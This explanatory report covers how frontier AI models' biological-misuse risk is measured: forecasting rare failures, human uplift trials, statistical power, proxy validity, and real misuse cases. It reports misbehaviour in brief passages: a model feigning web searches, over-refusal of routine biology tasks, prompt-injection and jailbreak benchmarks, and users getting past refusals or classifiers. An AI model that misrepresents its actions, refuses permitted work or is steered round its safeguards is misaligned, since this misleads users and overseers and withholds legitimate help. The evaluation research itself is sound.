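They trace the errors to three causes. The ten highest scores vary by chance, which on average makes the forecast slightly too high. The tail may also be curved, so a straight line gradually departs from it. Most seriously, the evaluation may contain no examples of a rare and especially dangerous kind of query. Suppose one query in 1,000 uses a new type of attack. An evaluation with 900 queries would have a 41 percent chance of including no such queries, while a deployment with 90,000 would include about 90. If the evaluation missed the attack, the fitted line would describe only the ordinary queries, and extending it could not reveal the attack.

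Schwarzer and Niekum suggest training the model itself so that its worst failures become easier to forecast. In two artificial settings, this reduced the squared forecast error by factors of 14 and 60. In their first attempts on the toxic prompts, the forecasts improved, but the models stopped giving usable replies and often produced only asterisks. A gentler version of the training reduced the error on these prompts by a factor of about three. The method is unproven on large models, and training against a risk score can lower the score without making the model safer.

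The original method mostly measured the chance of a single fixed sentence, a weakness that better estimates for each query would remove. Angell and colleagues estimate the chance of any harmful answer by sampling from a version of the model altered to be less safe. They weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. If 100 of 500 answers were harmful and each was 2,000 times less likely under the original, the estimate would be 100/500 × 1/2,000, or 0.01 percent. Their method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, but it requires access to the model's weights.

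They also used these estimates to predict the worst case among unseen queries. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easy. They wrote 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests and divided them at random between an evaluation set and a deployment set only about 2.3 times as large, so nearly every request in the deployment set also had a rewording in the evaluation set. Their other results suggest that truly new queries would be harder to predict, since a harmless-looking change of wording could alter the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

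**Replaying real conversations** avoids artificial queries. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI gave a new model past ChatGPT conversations, cut off after a user's message, had it write the next reply, and counted several kinds of misbehaviour. Across three releases, most of the predicted rates were within a factor of two to five of the rates they measured after release.

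This is stronger evidence than a split of one dataset, because the predictions for GPT-5.4 were fixed before the team looked at the measurements from real use. But for that model, the method was no better overall than assuming every rate would be unchanged from the previous model. Its largest error was for a behaviour in which the model used its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched. The method predicted a rate of 1.7 per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times the prediction. Williams and colleagues attribute most of this error to differences between the simulated and real environments, which they may be able to fix.

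Counting misbehaviour directly raises the problem of null results again. By the rule of three, 100,000 conversations without misbehaviour show only that the rate is below about 0.003 percent. Williams and colleagues note that a catastrophic failure occurring once in 10 million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The chance of seeing it would be about 10 percent.

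**Sampling in stages** can reach such rare events without extrapolating. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) start with random prompts, keep those that produce the most extreme answers, and generate similar prompts from them. They repeat this until some answers reach the target level, then multiply the shares kept at each stage by the share of final prompts whose answers reach the target. If they kept the top 10 percent three times, and 20 percent of the final prompts produced answers at the target level, the estimate would be 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02 percent.

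The method needs only a model's answers, so it worked on GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, with as few as 200 evaluations. But for those two models it measured only excessively long answers, not dangerous ones. The prompts were artificial strings of word fragments, and the results depended on how the prompts were generated. Eshra and colleagues therefore present their figures as a controlled comparison between models, not as estimates of how often users would see the behaviour.

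Extrapolation needs no actual failures, but it can miss a kind of attack that the evaluation lacks. Sampling methods measure rare events more directly, but Schwarzer and Niekum warn that deliberately producing many severe failures may itself be dangerous. Both approaches need many answers that a computer can score. The evaluators in the twelve-case example have only 12 expert-labelled cases, so the ten highest scores would be almost the whole set rather than its tail. They could not use those scores for such a forecast and would have to rely on the upper bound of 22 percent.

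## Measuring how much a model helps people

Evaluators have to test people to find out how much a model would help an attacker, because that depends on what the attacker can do without it. A model that fails all 12 end-to-end problems could still be dangerous if its user can do the parts it gets wrong, while one that solves most of them might add nothing for someone who could already solve them alone.

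Suppose the technicians in the example's threat model solve 40 percent of the ordinary problems when they have the model as well as the internet and standard software. The model has doubled their success rate if they solve 20 percent without it, but has hardly helped them if they solve 38 percent, even though its own score is 25 percent in both cases.

### Comparing people, the model, and the two together

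Vaccaro and colleagues recommend measuring performance on the same tasks under three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as search engines, the model working alone, and people working with the model. Besides the uplift ratio, which divides people's performance with the model by their performance without it, these results give a second ratio:

*synergy, S = people with the model / the better of people alone and the model alone*

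If technicians succeed 20 percent of the time alone and 40 percent with the model, and the model alone succeeds 25 percent of the time, uplift is 40/20, or 2, and synergy is 40/25, or 1.6. Synergy above 1 means that the technicians and the model achieve more together than either does alone.

Without results for the model alone, evaluators could think people worked with the model when they only copied its answers. When Zhang and colleagues tested novices on questions about human pathogens, the novices scored 10.4 percent with the internet and 41.3 percent with AI models. The models alone averaged 41.1 percent. Uplift, the novices' score with models divided by their score with the internet, was about 4. Synergy, their score with models divided by the models' own score, was about 1, so the novices added almost nothing to what the models could do. On molecular biology, novices with models scored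 25.3 percent and the best model alone scored 49.2 percent, so testing only that model would have greatly overstated what the novices could do with help.

Uplift also depends on how well people know the model, how long they can work with it and what software surrounds it. Vaccaro and colleagues advise evaluators to set these conditions in advance and to vary them where possible.

### Why the uplift ratio is unstable near zero

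The uplift ratio has no units, so evaluators can use it to compare tasks with different scoring systems. But when very few people succeed without the model, one person's result can change the ratio greatly. In the laboratory trial described below, for example, 4 of 77 people with models completed the main sequence of tasks, compared with 5 of 76 without.

| Successes without models, out of 76 | Uplift ratio | Difference in success rates |
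|---|---|---|
| 5 (the actual result) | 0.79 | −1.4 points |
| 2 | 2.0 | +2.6 points |
| 1 | 3.9 | +3.9 points |
| 0 | Infinite | +5.2 points |

In a small trial, the infinite ratio that Vaccaro and colleagues treat as a warning could easily be a false alarm. If none of the 76 people without models had succeeded, their true success rate could still have been as high as 3.9 percent, by the same calculation as for 12 failures. Even if the 5.2 percent success rate with models were exact, the true uplift ratio could have been as low as 1.3.

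When a task is easy, the uplift ratio can understate how much a model helps. If 55 percent of people succeed without the model, the ratio cannot exceed about 1.8, even if everyone succeeds with it. Evaluators should therefore report both success rates beside the ratio.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran the largest published trial of uplift in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which had 153 participants with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use AI models and the internet, and 76 to use only the internet. Participants in both groups worked without human guidance in up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025.

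The models were the latest from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block hazardous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using such models before they were randomly assigned to groups. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks resembled the steps of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but used harmless substitutes. The organisers set goals without giving instructions, and participants had to choose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues chose completion of the middle three tasks as the main outcome.

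| Task | Success, internet only | Success, with models | Uplift ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 77.6 percent | 81.8 percent | 1.05 |
| Growing cells | 55.3 percent | 68.8 percent | 1.25 |
| Joining pieces of DNA | 18.4 percent | 15.6 percent | 0.85 |
| Producing a harmless virus | 11.8 percent | 18.2 percent | 1.54 |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6 percent | 10.4 percent | 1.58 |
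| All of the middle three | 6.6 percent | 5.2 percent | 0.79 |

The 95 percent interval for the main outcome's ratio runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three-quarters or more than doubling it. Only nine people completed the sequence, too few to distinguish between these possibilities.

The clearest sign of a benefit was in growing cells, where people with models succeeded about six days sooner on average. They also succeeded more often, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (one-sided p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider, with 79.7 percent of those with models succeeding and 62.5 percent of those without (p = 0.025). Hong and colleagues conclude that models improved performance on this task. They are probably right, but the comparison among regular attendees excludes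 people who dropped out, which can upset the balance that random assignment creates. Hong and colleagues also tested several outcomes without correcting for the number of tests.

People with models also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of the group with models completed the step. Anyone who reaches a late step has already completed the earlier ones, so these 21 results are not independent evidence. A statistical model that accounted for the order of the steps gave a probability of 81 to 96 percent, depending on the task, that AI helped people progress. This matters because an attacker who gets further in eight weeks might eventually finish if given more time.

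### What pooling the five tasks added

After the trial, Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. This gave them 279 successes to analyse instead of nine. The model estimates the effect of AI on each task, with partial pooling across the five. It also allows for differences in skill between participants, because someone who succeeds at one task is more likely to succeed at the others. It uses the average effect and how much the effects vary to predict the uplift on a new task of the same kind.

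The predicted uplift is 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and the estimated probability that AI helps on such a task is 85.5 percent. For the main three-task sequence, the estimated uplift is 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

Pooling therefore changed the estimated effect on the main outcome from slightly harmful to modestly helpful. The two easiest tasks supplied 217 of the 279 successes, so the estimate depends heavily on the assumption that effects on easy tasks are informative about effects on hard ones. There is some reason to doubt this assumption, because the AI models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often recommended the wrong materials for joining DNA. Hong and colleagues also chose this analysis after the main result proved uninformative, though other versions of the statistical model gave broadly similar pooled estimates.

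The trial is good evidence against a very large effect for these novices, tasks and models, but it does not show that uplift was absent. The intervals for the raw ratio of 0.79 and the pooled ratio of 1.42 both include a doubling, and the pooled estimate suggests some benefit. The trial is weaker evidence about a whole project, because participants did not have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory or join the tasks together.

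### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size. To compare two success rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, at the usual two-sided 5 percent standard with 80 percent power, the number of people needed in each group is approximately:

*n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²*

The 1.96 comes from the 5 percent standard and the 0.84 from the 80 percent power. Detecting a doubling from 6.6 to 13.2 percent requires 7.84 × 0.176 / 0.00436, or about 320, people in each group. That is 640 in total, more than four times as many as took part.

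| Success without the model | Success with it | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 40 percent | 80 |
| 6.6 percent | 13.2 percent | 320 |
| 1 percent | 2 percent | 2,300 |

When planning the trial, Hong and colleagues assumed from pilot simulations that 18.8 percent of people would complete the main sequence without models and 40.4 percent with them. With about 75 people per group, that would have given the trial 90 percent power. Outside experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12 and 27 percent. The tasks were harder than any of them expected, and Hong and colleagues later calculated that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

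Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety trials should aim for 95 percent power, because missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm. Detecting the same doubling would then take about 530 people per group. For the same reason, they advise against relying on strict corrections for multiple tests. An uplift trial starts from the assumption that the model doesn't help, so these corrections make real uplift easier to miss. When evaluators instead test for the absence of an ability, the corrections guard against false clearances.

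Early studies were much smaller. Vaccaro and colleagues list two. An OpenAI study of research tasks related to biological threats had 25 people in each condition and found an uplift of 1.15. A RAND study had 15 teams plan biological attacks and found an uplift of 0.94. Neither result was significant; *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) gives a p-value of 0.64 for RAND's. These studies established the practice of comparing people with and without a model, but they were too small to rule out moderate uplift. Similarly, in Anthropic's 2025 tests of attack planning, an uplift of 2.5 with Claude Opus 4 was significant and one of 1.7 with Claude Sonnet 4 was not, but Sonnet 4 may still have helped.

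In the twelve-case example, evaluators who wanted to detect a rise from 20 to 40 percent would need about 160 technicians if each attempted one problem, and experts would have to grade all the answers. The evaluators could recruit fewer people by giving each several problems, some with the model and some without. But one person's results tend to be similar, and a technician might learn something from the model that helps on later problems attempted without it.

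### Why novices gained more on a computer

Zhang and colleagues found much larger uplift with models of the same generation. Their 57 participants worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered most of the questions, alternating between using models and using only the internet. The other 47 had scientific or technical backgrounds and programming experience. Zhang and colleagues randomly assigned them to one of these two conditions for longer computing tasks, and most did only one task.

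Access to models raised average accuracy from about 5 percent to just over 17 percent. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, which compares the number of successes per failure (95 percent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself rose by a factor of about 3.5.

Novices with models outscored those without on seven of the eight sets. On SecureBio's virology test, they averaged 27.7 percent, compared with 5.1 percent for novices without models and 22.2 percent for experts. On a DNA-fragment design task, they averaged 77.8 percent, compared with 16.7 percent without models. The exception was a long virology problem, on which people with models scored 53.4 percent and people without them scored 58.2 percent. Zhang and colleagues had given both groups the key scientific paper, so the models had less to add. An uplift trial can therefore show a low result because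 the control group received unusually good help.

The odds ratio gives a fairer comparison with the laboratory trial because it has no ceiling on easy tasks. The odds ratios for the trial's five tasks ranged from about 0.8 to 1.8, all well below 4.16. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review that compares the two studies, suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical laboratory work.

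That is the most likely explanation. On a written question, a novice can submit the model's answer without understanding it. In a laboratory, the same person has to carry out the advice, notice when something goes wrong and describe the problem well enough to get help. Mistakes also take longer to discover. When novices with models said they were completely certain of an answer, they were right only about 45 percent of the time. In an experiment, such misplaced confidence could waste several days.

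Both groups in the laboratory trial named YouTube as the most helpful resource, which suggests that they needed to see techniques demonstrated. Two in five of the participants who had access to models never uploaded an image. Participants who used the models more did not do significantly better at growing cells, but the estimate is too imprecise to show that heavier use made no difference.

The computer study also has weaknesses. Only ten people answered the questions in six of the eight sets, so the study provides limited evidence about how uplift varies between people. Some participants had experience of testing language models, so they may have used them better than most novices would. On one general-knowledge test, novices with models scored 27.8 percent, compared with 21.1 percent for the best model alone. Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that people add something on open-ended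 questions, but there were only 18 questions, and a few participants had found some of the test's questions online. These problems are unlikely to explain the whole difference between the two conditions, because it appeared on so many kinds of question.

### Showing that uplift is small

A trial that finds no significant uplift does not show that there is none. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend equivalence testing to support a claim of safety. It works like Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's test for a missing ability, but sets the threshold on uplift instead of the model's success rate. The full method uses two one-sided tests to rule out a large effect in either direction, but a safety claim needs only the test against the upper limit.

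Suppose the evaluators in the laboratory trial had decided that a doubling of the success rate would matter. If models doubled it, a result as low as 4 successes with a model against 5 without one would occur about 7 percent of the time. This is just above the usual 5 percent threshold, so the trial cannot rule out a doubling. It can rule out a fivefold increase, which Vaccaro and colleagues give as an example of an effect worth detecting.

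The limit should therefore come from the threat model. If 66 of 1,000 novices would complete the main sequence without help, doubling that rate would add 66 successes, and a fivefold increase would add 264. Evaluators who worry about many possible attackers would have good reason to reject a fivefold limit.

Evaluators must also decide whether to express the limit as a ratio or a difference. Doubling a success rate of 6.6 percent would raise it by 6.6 percentage points. The trial would narrowly rule out a rise that large, because the upper limit for the difference is 5.4 points at the same standard. The ratio test is harder to pass because it accounts for uncertainty about the success rate without models. If evaluators chose between the two tests after seeing the results, they could pick the one the model passed.

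Evaluators need a large trial to rule out a substantial effect, even when the model doesn't help at all. If 6.6 percent of people succeed both with and without the model, evaluators would need roughly 370 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of ruling out that the model doubles the success rate.

### Results that arrive after the models have changed

The laboratory trial ended in August 2025 and its results appeared in February 2026. OpenAI released GPT-5 during the trial, so participants could use it for only about the last two weeks. By the time a large trial is complete, attackers may have access to better models than the ones it tested.

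Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, told Hindustan Times (*How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*) that the models often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". SecureBio and RAND then studied the participants' conversations with the models. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reports that the 2025 models frequently gave incorrect advice and that 2026 models were more accurate. If bad advice held participants back as much as a lack of practical skill did, repeating the trial with newer models would probably find more uplift. But correct advice only helps people who ask for it and can follow it, so checking the advice cannot replace testing people with the newer models.

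Trials with 2026 models have so far mostly tested planning. In an Anthropic trial, biologists with doctorates scored 0.64 out of 1 on plans for catastrophic biological scenarios with a model, and 0.37 with only the internet. This is a significant gain for people who already had expertise, a group the novice trials leave out, but even the best plans were not fully viable.

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial in which novices planned how to reconstruct a virus. Assessors looked for 14 elements that a workable plan should contain. The results were not statistically significant, and nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Reflection says laboratory trials for more capable models are at an early stage.

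Reflection compared Beam with Kimi K3, another developer's model, rather than with the internet alone. This is a sensible way to estimate what releasing Beam would add if attackers can already use Kimi K3, but it does not measure how much either model helps compared with having no model. If people succeeded 1.3 times as often with each new model as with the one before, every comparison might look acceptable, yet after five releases they would succeed 3.7 times as often. Evaluators can detect this cumulative increase by including a group that has only the internet in every trial.

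## Checking whether the proxies track the hazard

People in an uplift trial and the model in the twelve-case example both work on a harmless proxy, and their results on the dangerous task might be quite different. Whether evaluators can draw conclusions about that task from a proxy score is a question of validity, the degree to which evidence supports how they interpret and use the score.

### From a score to a conclusion

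A test can be valid for one use but not another, a principle that Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, take from research on exams. SecureBio's virology test, for example, may reliably show which of two models knows more virology but be a poor guide to whether either could help a novice in a laboratory.

In the twelve-case example, evaluators who want to draw a conclusion about danger have to defend four claims:

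1. The model would solve between 5.5 and 57.2 percent of all problems of this kind.
2. Solving these problems takes the skill they were written to test.
3. That skill carries over from the harmless version to the dangerous step.
4. A technician with the model would get past that step more often than one without it.

The confidence interval supports only the first claim. An uplift trial provides evidence about the fourth, but only for the harmless version. Testing specialists have a check for each way the rest of the argument could fail.

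| Part of validity | Check | If nobody can run the dangerous task |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage (content validity) | Experts match the test's tasks to the steps in the threat model | Still possible |
| Agreement (convergent validity) | Compare with a different kind of test of the same ability | Still possible, with other proxies |
| Separation (discriminant validity) | Compare with tests of general ability | Still possible |
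| Prediction (predictive validity) | Compare with a later outcome | Possible only for harmless outcomes |
| Transfer (ecological validity) | Repeat the test in more realistic conditions | Possible up to a harmless analogue |

Evaluators can mostly check proxies only indirectly, because almost no biological attacks have happened and test scores therefore can't be correlated with them. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) reviewed 373 studies in *EvalSafetyGap* and warn that scores can improve while the abilities they represent remain uncertain. A proxy could therefore pass every available check and still be wrong about the hazard, though failing any of them is a good reason to distrust it.

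### Whether the test covers the dangerous task

Evaluators can check coverage by asking experts who did not write the test to list the steps in the threat model and mark which ones each task represents. *ABC-Bench* (2026), which presents SecureBio's three tasks for AI agents, recommends choosing tasks that together follow a path to harm, so that the results can help estimate whether a model could complete the whole path. The chemical and biological tests in Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) cover knowledge and experimental design, and the report acknowledges that they leave out other abilities that could matter in practice.

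A task can also cover the right subject but let a model pass without the right skill. Kalaitzidis (2026), in *The Evaluation Trap*, proposes rejecting a benchmark if a system without the claimed ability could satisfy it. This is a demanding standard, but evaluators can apply a simple version by giving the test to a crude program. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* notes that simple features, such as the length of a genetic sequence, are enough to solve some biological benchmarks. If a program that measured only length also solved 3 of the 12 problems in the example, the model's score would be little evidence of biological skill. This check needs no new expert labels when the answers have a fixed form.

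### An audit of four agent-safety tests

Wang, Han and colleagues ran several of these checks in July 2026 on benchmarks for AI agents. These benchmarks measure safe behaviour rather than hazardous ability, but the same problems can arise in both kinds of test. In R-Judge, a model reads records of agents' actions and judges whether the actions were unsafe. InjecAgent and AgentDojo test whether an agent obeys malicious instructions hidden in material it reads, and AgentHarm tests whether it carries out harmful tasks. The team tested up to 22 models from nine developers, once each, and measured general knowledge with two standard exams, MMLU and GPQA.

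R-Judge failed the crude-program check. Its main score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records that a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" verdicts that are right. Since 52.7 percent of the 571 records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" scores:

*F1 = 2 × 0.527 / (1 + 0.527) = 0.69*

Five of the 21 models with valid results scored lower than the program, although all five could distinguish safe from unsafe records to some extent. OpenAI's o3-mini cleared 97 percent of the safe records but scored only 0.702. The program would have scored 0.5, no better than guessing, on balanced accuracy, which averages performance on safe and unsafe records.

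The benchmarks also ranked models differently. Of the 18 models with results on R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm, Llama-3.1-8B had the best AgentHarm score but correctly labelled only 4 percent of R-Judge's safe records as safe, the lowest share of the 18. This is possibly because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model can score well. The benchmarks measure different things, so the disagreement does not invalidate any of them, but a developer who substituted one for another could choose a different model as the safest.

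AgentHarm and StrongREJECT measure nearly the same behaviour, and their results agreed, with a rank correlation of 0.72 after adjustment for general knowledge. StrongREJECT tests whether models comply with harmful requests when users try to get round the models' safeguards. The correlation was based on only 19 models, and its 95 percent interval was wide, from 0.17 to 0.97. A similar comparison between InjecAgent and AgentDojo was inconclusive because only five models had AgentDojo results.

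The audit also shows that evaluators who check a new proxy against another test on only half a dozen models can easily find a relationship that is not there. Among the first seven models, those that did better at clearing R-Judge's safe records tended to do worse on AgentHarm, with a correlation of −0.64. Among all 18, the correlation was 0.02. When the team drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in one direction or the other, about the share expected if the two tests were unrelated.

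The team planned each stage after seeing the previous results and treats its analyses as exploratory. The F1 result follows from the scoring formula, so it does not depend on how the stages were planned.

### Why almost any two tests correlate

Even a correlation across hundreds of models can mislead. Models differ greatly in general ability, and more capable models tend to do better at everything, so scores on two tests can rise together even if the tests don't measure the same specific skill.

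In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) showed how often this happens with safety benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability and calculated the single weighted combination that best captured how the models differed. This combination accounted for 70.8 percent of the variation in scores. They then measured how closely each safety benchmark correlated with it.

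| Benchmark | What it tests | Rank correlation with general ability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Helpfulness in conversation | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups of people equally | 0.33 |
| Sycophancy | Not merely repeating the user's views | −0.67 |

The first three safety benchmarks correlated more strongly with general ability than the tests of general ability did with one another on average (0.675). A developer could therefore improve those safety scores by training a larger model, then present the gain as progress on safety, which Ren and colleagues call "safetywashing". Safety does not always improve with ability, since the more capable models did worse on sycophancy, repeating users' views more.

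The scoring rule can also determine what a test measures. Ren and colleagues compared two measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy. One had a correlation of 0.96 with accuracy on the same questions, and the other had a correlation of 0.20. In the agent-safety audit, balanced accuracy on R-Judge had a correlation of 0.71 with MMLU scores, while the share of safe records correctly cleared had a correlation of 0.16.

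A little arithmetic shows how large a spurious correlation can be. Suppose a proxy and a second biology test each have a correlation of 0.8 with general ability and share nothing else. Their correlation with each other would still be 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.64. If evaluators observed a correlation of 0.70, they could remove the part due to general ability:

*(0.70 − 0.8 × 0.8) / (1 − 0.8²) = 0.17*

An apparently strong agreement would then be very weak evidence of a shared biological skill. The adjustment is also only as accurate as the measure of general ability. If the exams used to measure general ability had a correlation of 0.9 with it, two tests that shared only general ability would still have a correlation of 0.25 after adjustment.

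A good proxy for a hazardous capability may track general ability, because dangerous work may itself depend on general skill. But such a proxy adds little to ordinary benchmarks, and agreement across models cannot establish that it would detect a model with an unusual strength in biology. Evaluators would learn more by comparing models of similar general ability, or two versions of one model that differ only in how much biology was in their training data. If the version trained on less biology did worse on both the proxy and a practical biology task, but about as well on everything else, the two tests would measure something in common that is specific to biology.

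A measure can also fail to separate hazardous tasks from routine ones because it responds to the subject rather than the danger. In *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and supporting software on 61 routine biology tasks and 46 that concealed a hazard. Refusal rates ranged from 7 to 74 percent on the routine tasks and from 1 to 62 percent on the hazardous ones. Many combinations refused routine tasks as often as hazardous ones, so a high refusal rate in biology may show only that a model avoids the subject.

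### The task-similarity proposal

Vaccaro and colleagues, who proposed forecasting uplift from benchmarks, also suggest a way to decide when a safe task can stand in for a dangerous one. Experts would score each task on 18 features. Four cover the thinking the task requires, six the subject knowledge, four the resources and four the risk, such as how easily others could detect the work. A formula then uses the scores to calculate how similar two tasks are, giving more weight to the features that matter most for the type of threat.

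Researchers would then measure uplift on many pairs of tasks and see how well uplift on one predicts uplift on the other. Only proxies that predict well for similar tasks could serve as evidence about less similar ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest a minimum out-of-sample R² of 0.25. This means that, on tasks researchers did not use to build the prediction, its squared error is at least 25% lower than that of always guessing the average.

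This would improve on choosing proxies by intuition, because anyone could inspect the descriptions and challenge them. But the minimum R² of 0.25 is low, because it reduces the typical error by only 13 percent. In the twelve-case example, predicting each related task from the average of the other four gave a typical error of 13 points, and a proxy that just met the minimum would reduce this to about 11. The paper's appendix sets a lower minimum, a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an R² of about 0.06 and reduces the typical error by 3 percent.

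Collecting the evidence would also take many measurements. An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of 0.5, and researchers would need about 29 pairs of tasks to have an 80 percent chance of distinguishing that from no correlation. Each pair requires two uplift measurements, and the paper's review found only nine published uplift ratios.

In the paper's worked example, the proxy is designing a procedure to make a harmless protein, and the target is planning how to acquire biological materials with both peaceful and harmful uses. The two tasks score 0.78 for similarity, and a logistic curve converts this into an 88 percent chance that the proxy is valid:

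*chance = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.75 − 1.59 × similarity))*

Vaccaro and colleagues say they assumed the values 0.75 and 1.59 for illustration. With those values, even two tasks with zero similarity would have a 68 percent chance of being a valid pair, so the 88 percent is not evidence. Similarity can also hide an important difference, as in this example, where designing a procedure and acquiring materials probably depend on different skills even if experts give them similar scores for difficulty and subject knowledge.

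### The last step to the dangerous task

The validation procedure requires measuring uplift on both the proxy and the target task, but evaluators use a proxy because they cannot run the target. They can test the relationship between proxy and target only on pairs of safe tasks, then assume that it also holds when the target is dangerous.

If a proxy correctly predicts the results of all ten safe tasks on which evaluators try it, its predictions could still be wrong for up to 26 percent of such tasks, by the same calculation as for a run of failures. The dangerous task is also not a random draw from such tasks. Developers train models to refuse it and sometimes remove the relevant data, and specialists may publish fewer practical details about it. These differences would make a model do worse on the dangerous task than the proxy predicts, but evaluators have no direct way to measure by how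 much, or to rule out a difference in the other direction.

Evaluators can use the safe tasks to test this kind of extrapolation. They could order the tasks by how closely they resemble the dangerous one, perhaps from written questions through computer work to harmless laboratory work, then hide the results for the closest task and predict them from the others. A failed prediction would be a strong reason not to extrapolate further, while a successful one would support extrapolating about as far again, provided that the dangerous material doesn't introduce a difficulty absent from the safe tasks.

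Existing uplift studies provide an informal test of whether results on one harmless task predict results on another. Anyone who had expected models to help novices as much in the laboratory as on a computer would have greatly overestimated the laboratory uplift. This is not a clean test, because the studies differed in their participants and tasks. The difference in uplift between a harmless laboratory task and a real weapon could well be larger than the difference between these two harmless tasks. Predicting results across safe tasks therefore makes a proxy more credible but does not establish that it tracks the dangerous task, which still depends on experts' judgement about what that task adds.

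### Distant from the risk, but perhaps early

*AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (Turner, 2026) introduces a preprint of the same name that reviews hundreds of papers on AI and biosecurity. The preprint is mostly about what biosecurity evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk. Turner offers it partly as an introduction for newcomers to the field, and was still looking for peer reviewers in September 2026. In a footnote, he reports refusals from nearly every model he tried when he asked AI agents to check the manuscript's facts, which fits the finding that models often refuse because of a request's subject rather than its hazard.

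A risk estimate would combine how many people might attempt an attack, the chance that each succeeds with and without a model, and the harm that a success would cause. A benchmark score is evidence about one part of the chance of success. If nobody with the other necessary skills wanted to use a model, its score could double with little change in the risk. The risk could also rise while scores stayed flat, if a capable group gained access to an existing model.

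The best defence of proxies is that they can give early warning without measuring risk. Scores on a knowledge test only have to rise before the danger does, so that evaluators know when to run more expensive tests. The difficult biology tasks that Ellison and colleagues identified could serve this purpose. Epoch AI is more doubtful because even benchmarks designed to capture practical laboratory skill miss many real-world complexities, so it is hard to know what a near-perfect score implies.

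A proxy is valid for early warning only if no model can acquire the dangerous ability while still scoring badly on the proxy. Evaluators can look for counterexamples among harmless tasks. For example, some specialised protein-design models are very good at practical design work but cannot answer written questions, so a written test would give no warning about them. A written test is more likely to meet the requirement for general chatbots, since a chatbot that cannot answer basic questions about laboratory work is unlikely to guide someone through it.

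Even a proxy that meets this requirement can support only some decisions. A rising score is a good reason to investigate and take precautions. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes such a response. Evaluations had clearly placed the company's 2025 models well below the point of meaningfully helping a sophisticated user with dangerous biological research, but the evidence for its current models is no longer certain, so it released the newest with stronger safeguards. A low score should reassure evaluators only if they also have good evidence that the ability cannot appear before the score rises.

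### Five cases of observed misuse

Cases of real misuse would be the most direct evidence of whether proxies track the hazard, but very few are public. Anthropic's report includes five in biology. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* dates the report to 10 September 2026. Anthropic says no private company had publicly shared such evidence before.

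In one case, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application on making a virus more dangerous. The investigation led to a platform that served dozens of life scientists and used another developer's model for requests that Claude would refuse. In another, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with two of Anthropic's weakest models while planning experiments on a virus with pandemic potential. In about an hour, a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, drafted an entire grant application on another family of viruses for a customer of an unauthorised reseller. The remaining two cases involved computational work on toxins, which could lead to medicines or to harmful substances.

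These cases are most useful for checking coverage, because a single real case is enough to expose a gap in a threat model. The users were working scientists who wanted help planning studies, analysing data and writing applications. Tests built only around a novice's questions would omit both these users and these tasks. The two toxin cases passed largely unimpeded through Anthropic's biological classifier, which was designed mainly to keep novices from building known weapons.

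The cases are much weaker evidence about whether test scores predict uplift. Anthropic judged that the researcher with the two weak models got mostly clerical help, and noted that this fitted its understanding of those models' abilities. That is reassuring, but the people who judged the help knew which models the researcher had used. A better check would be to have independent experts rate the help from transcripts that did not identify the model, then compare their ratings with the model's test scores.

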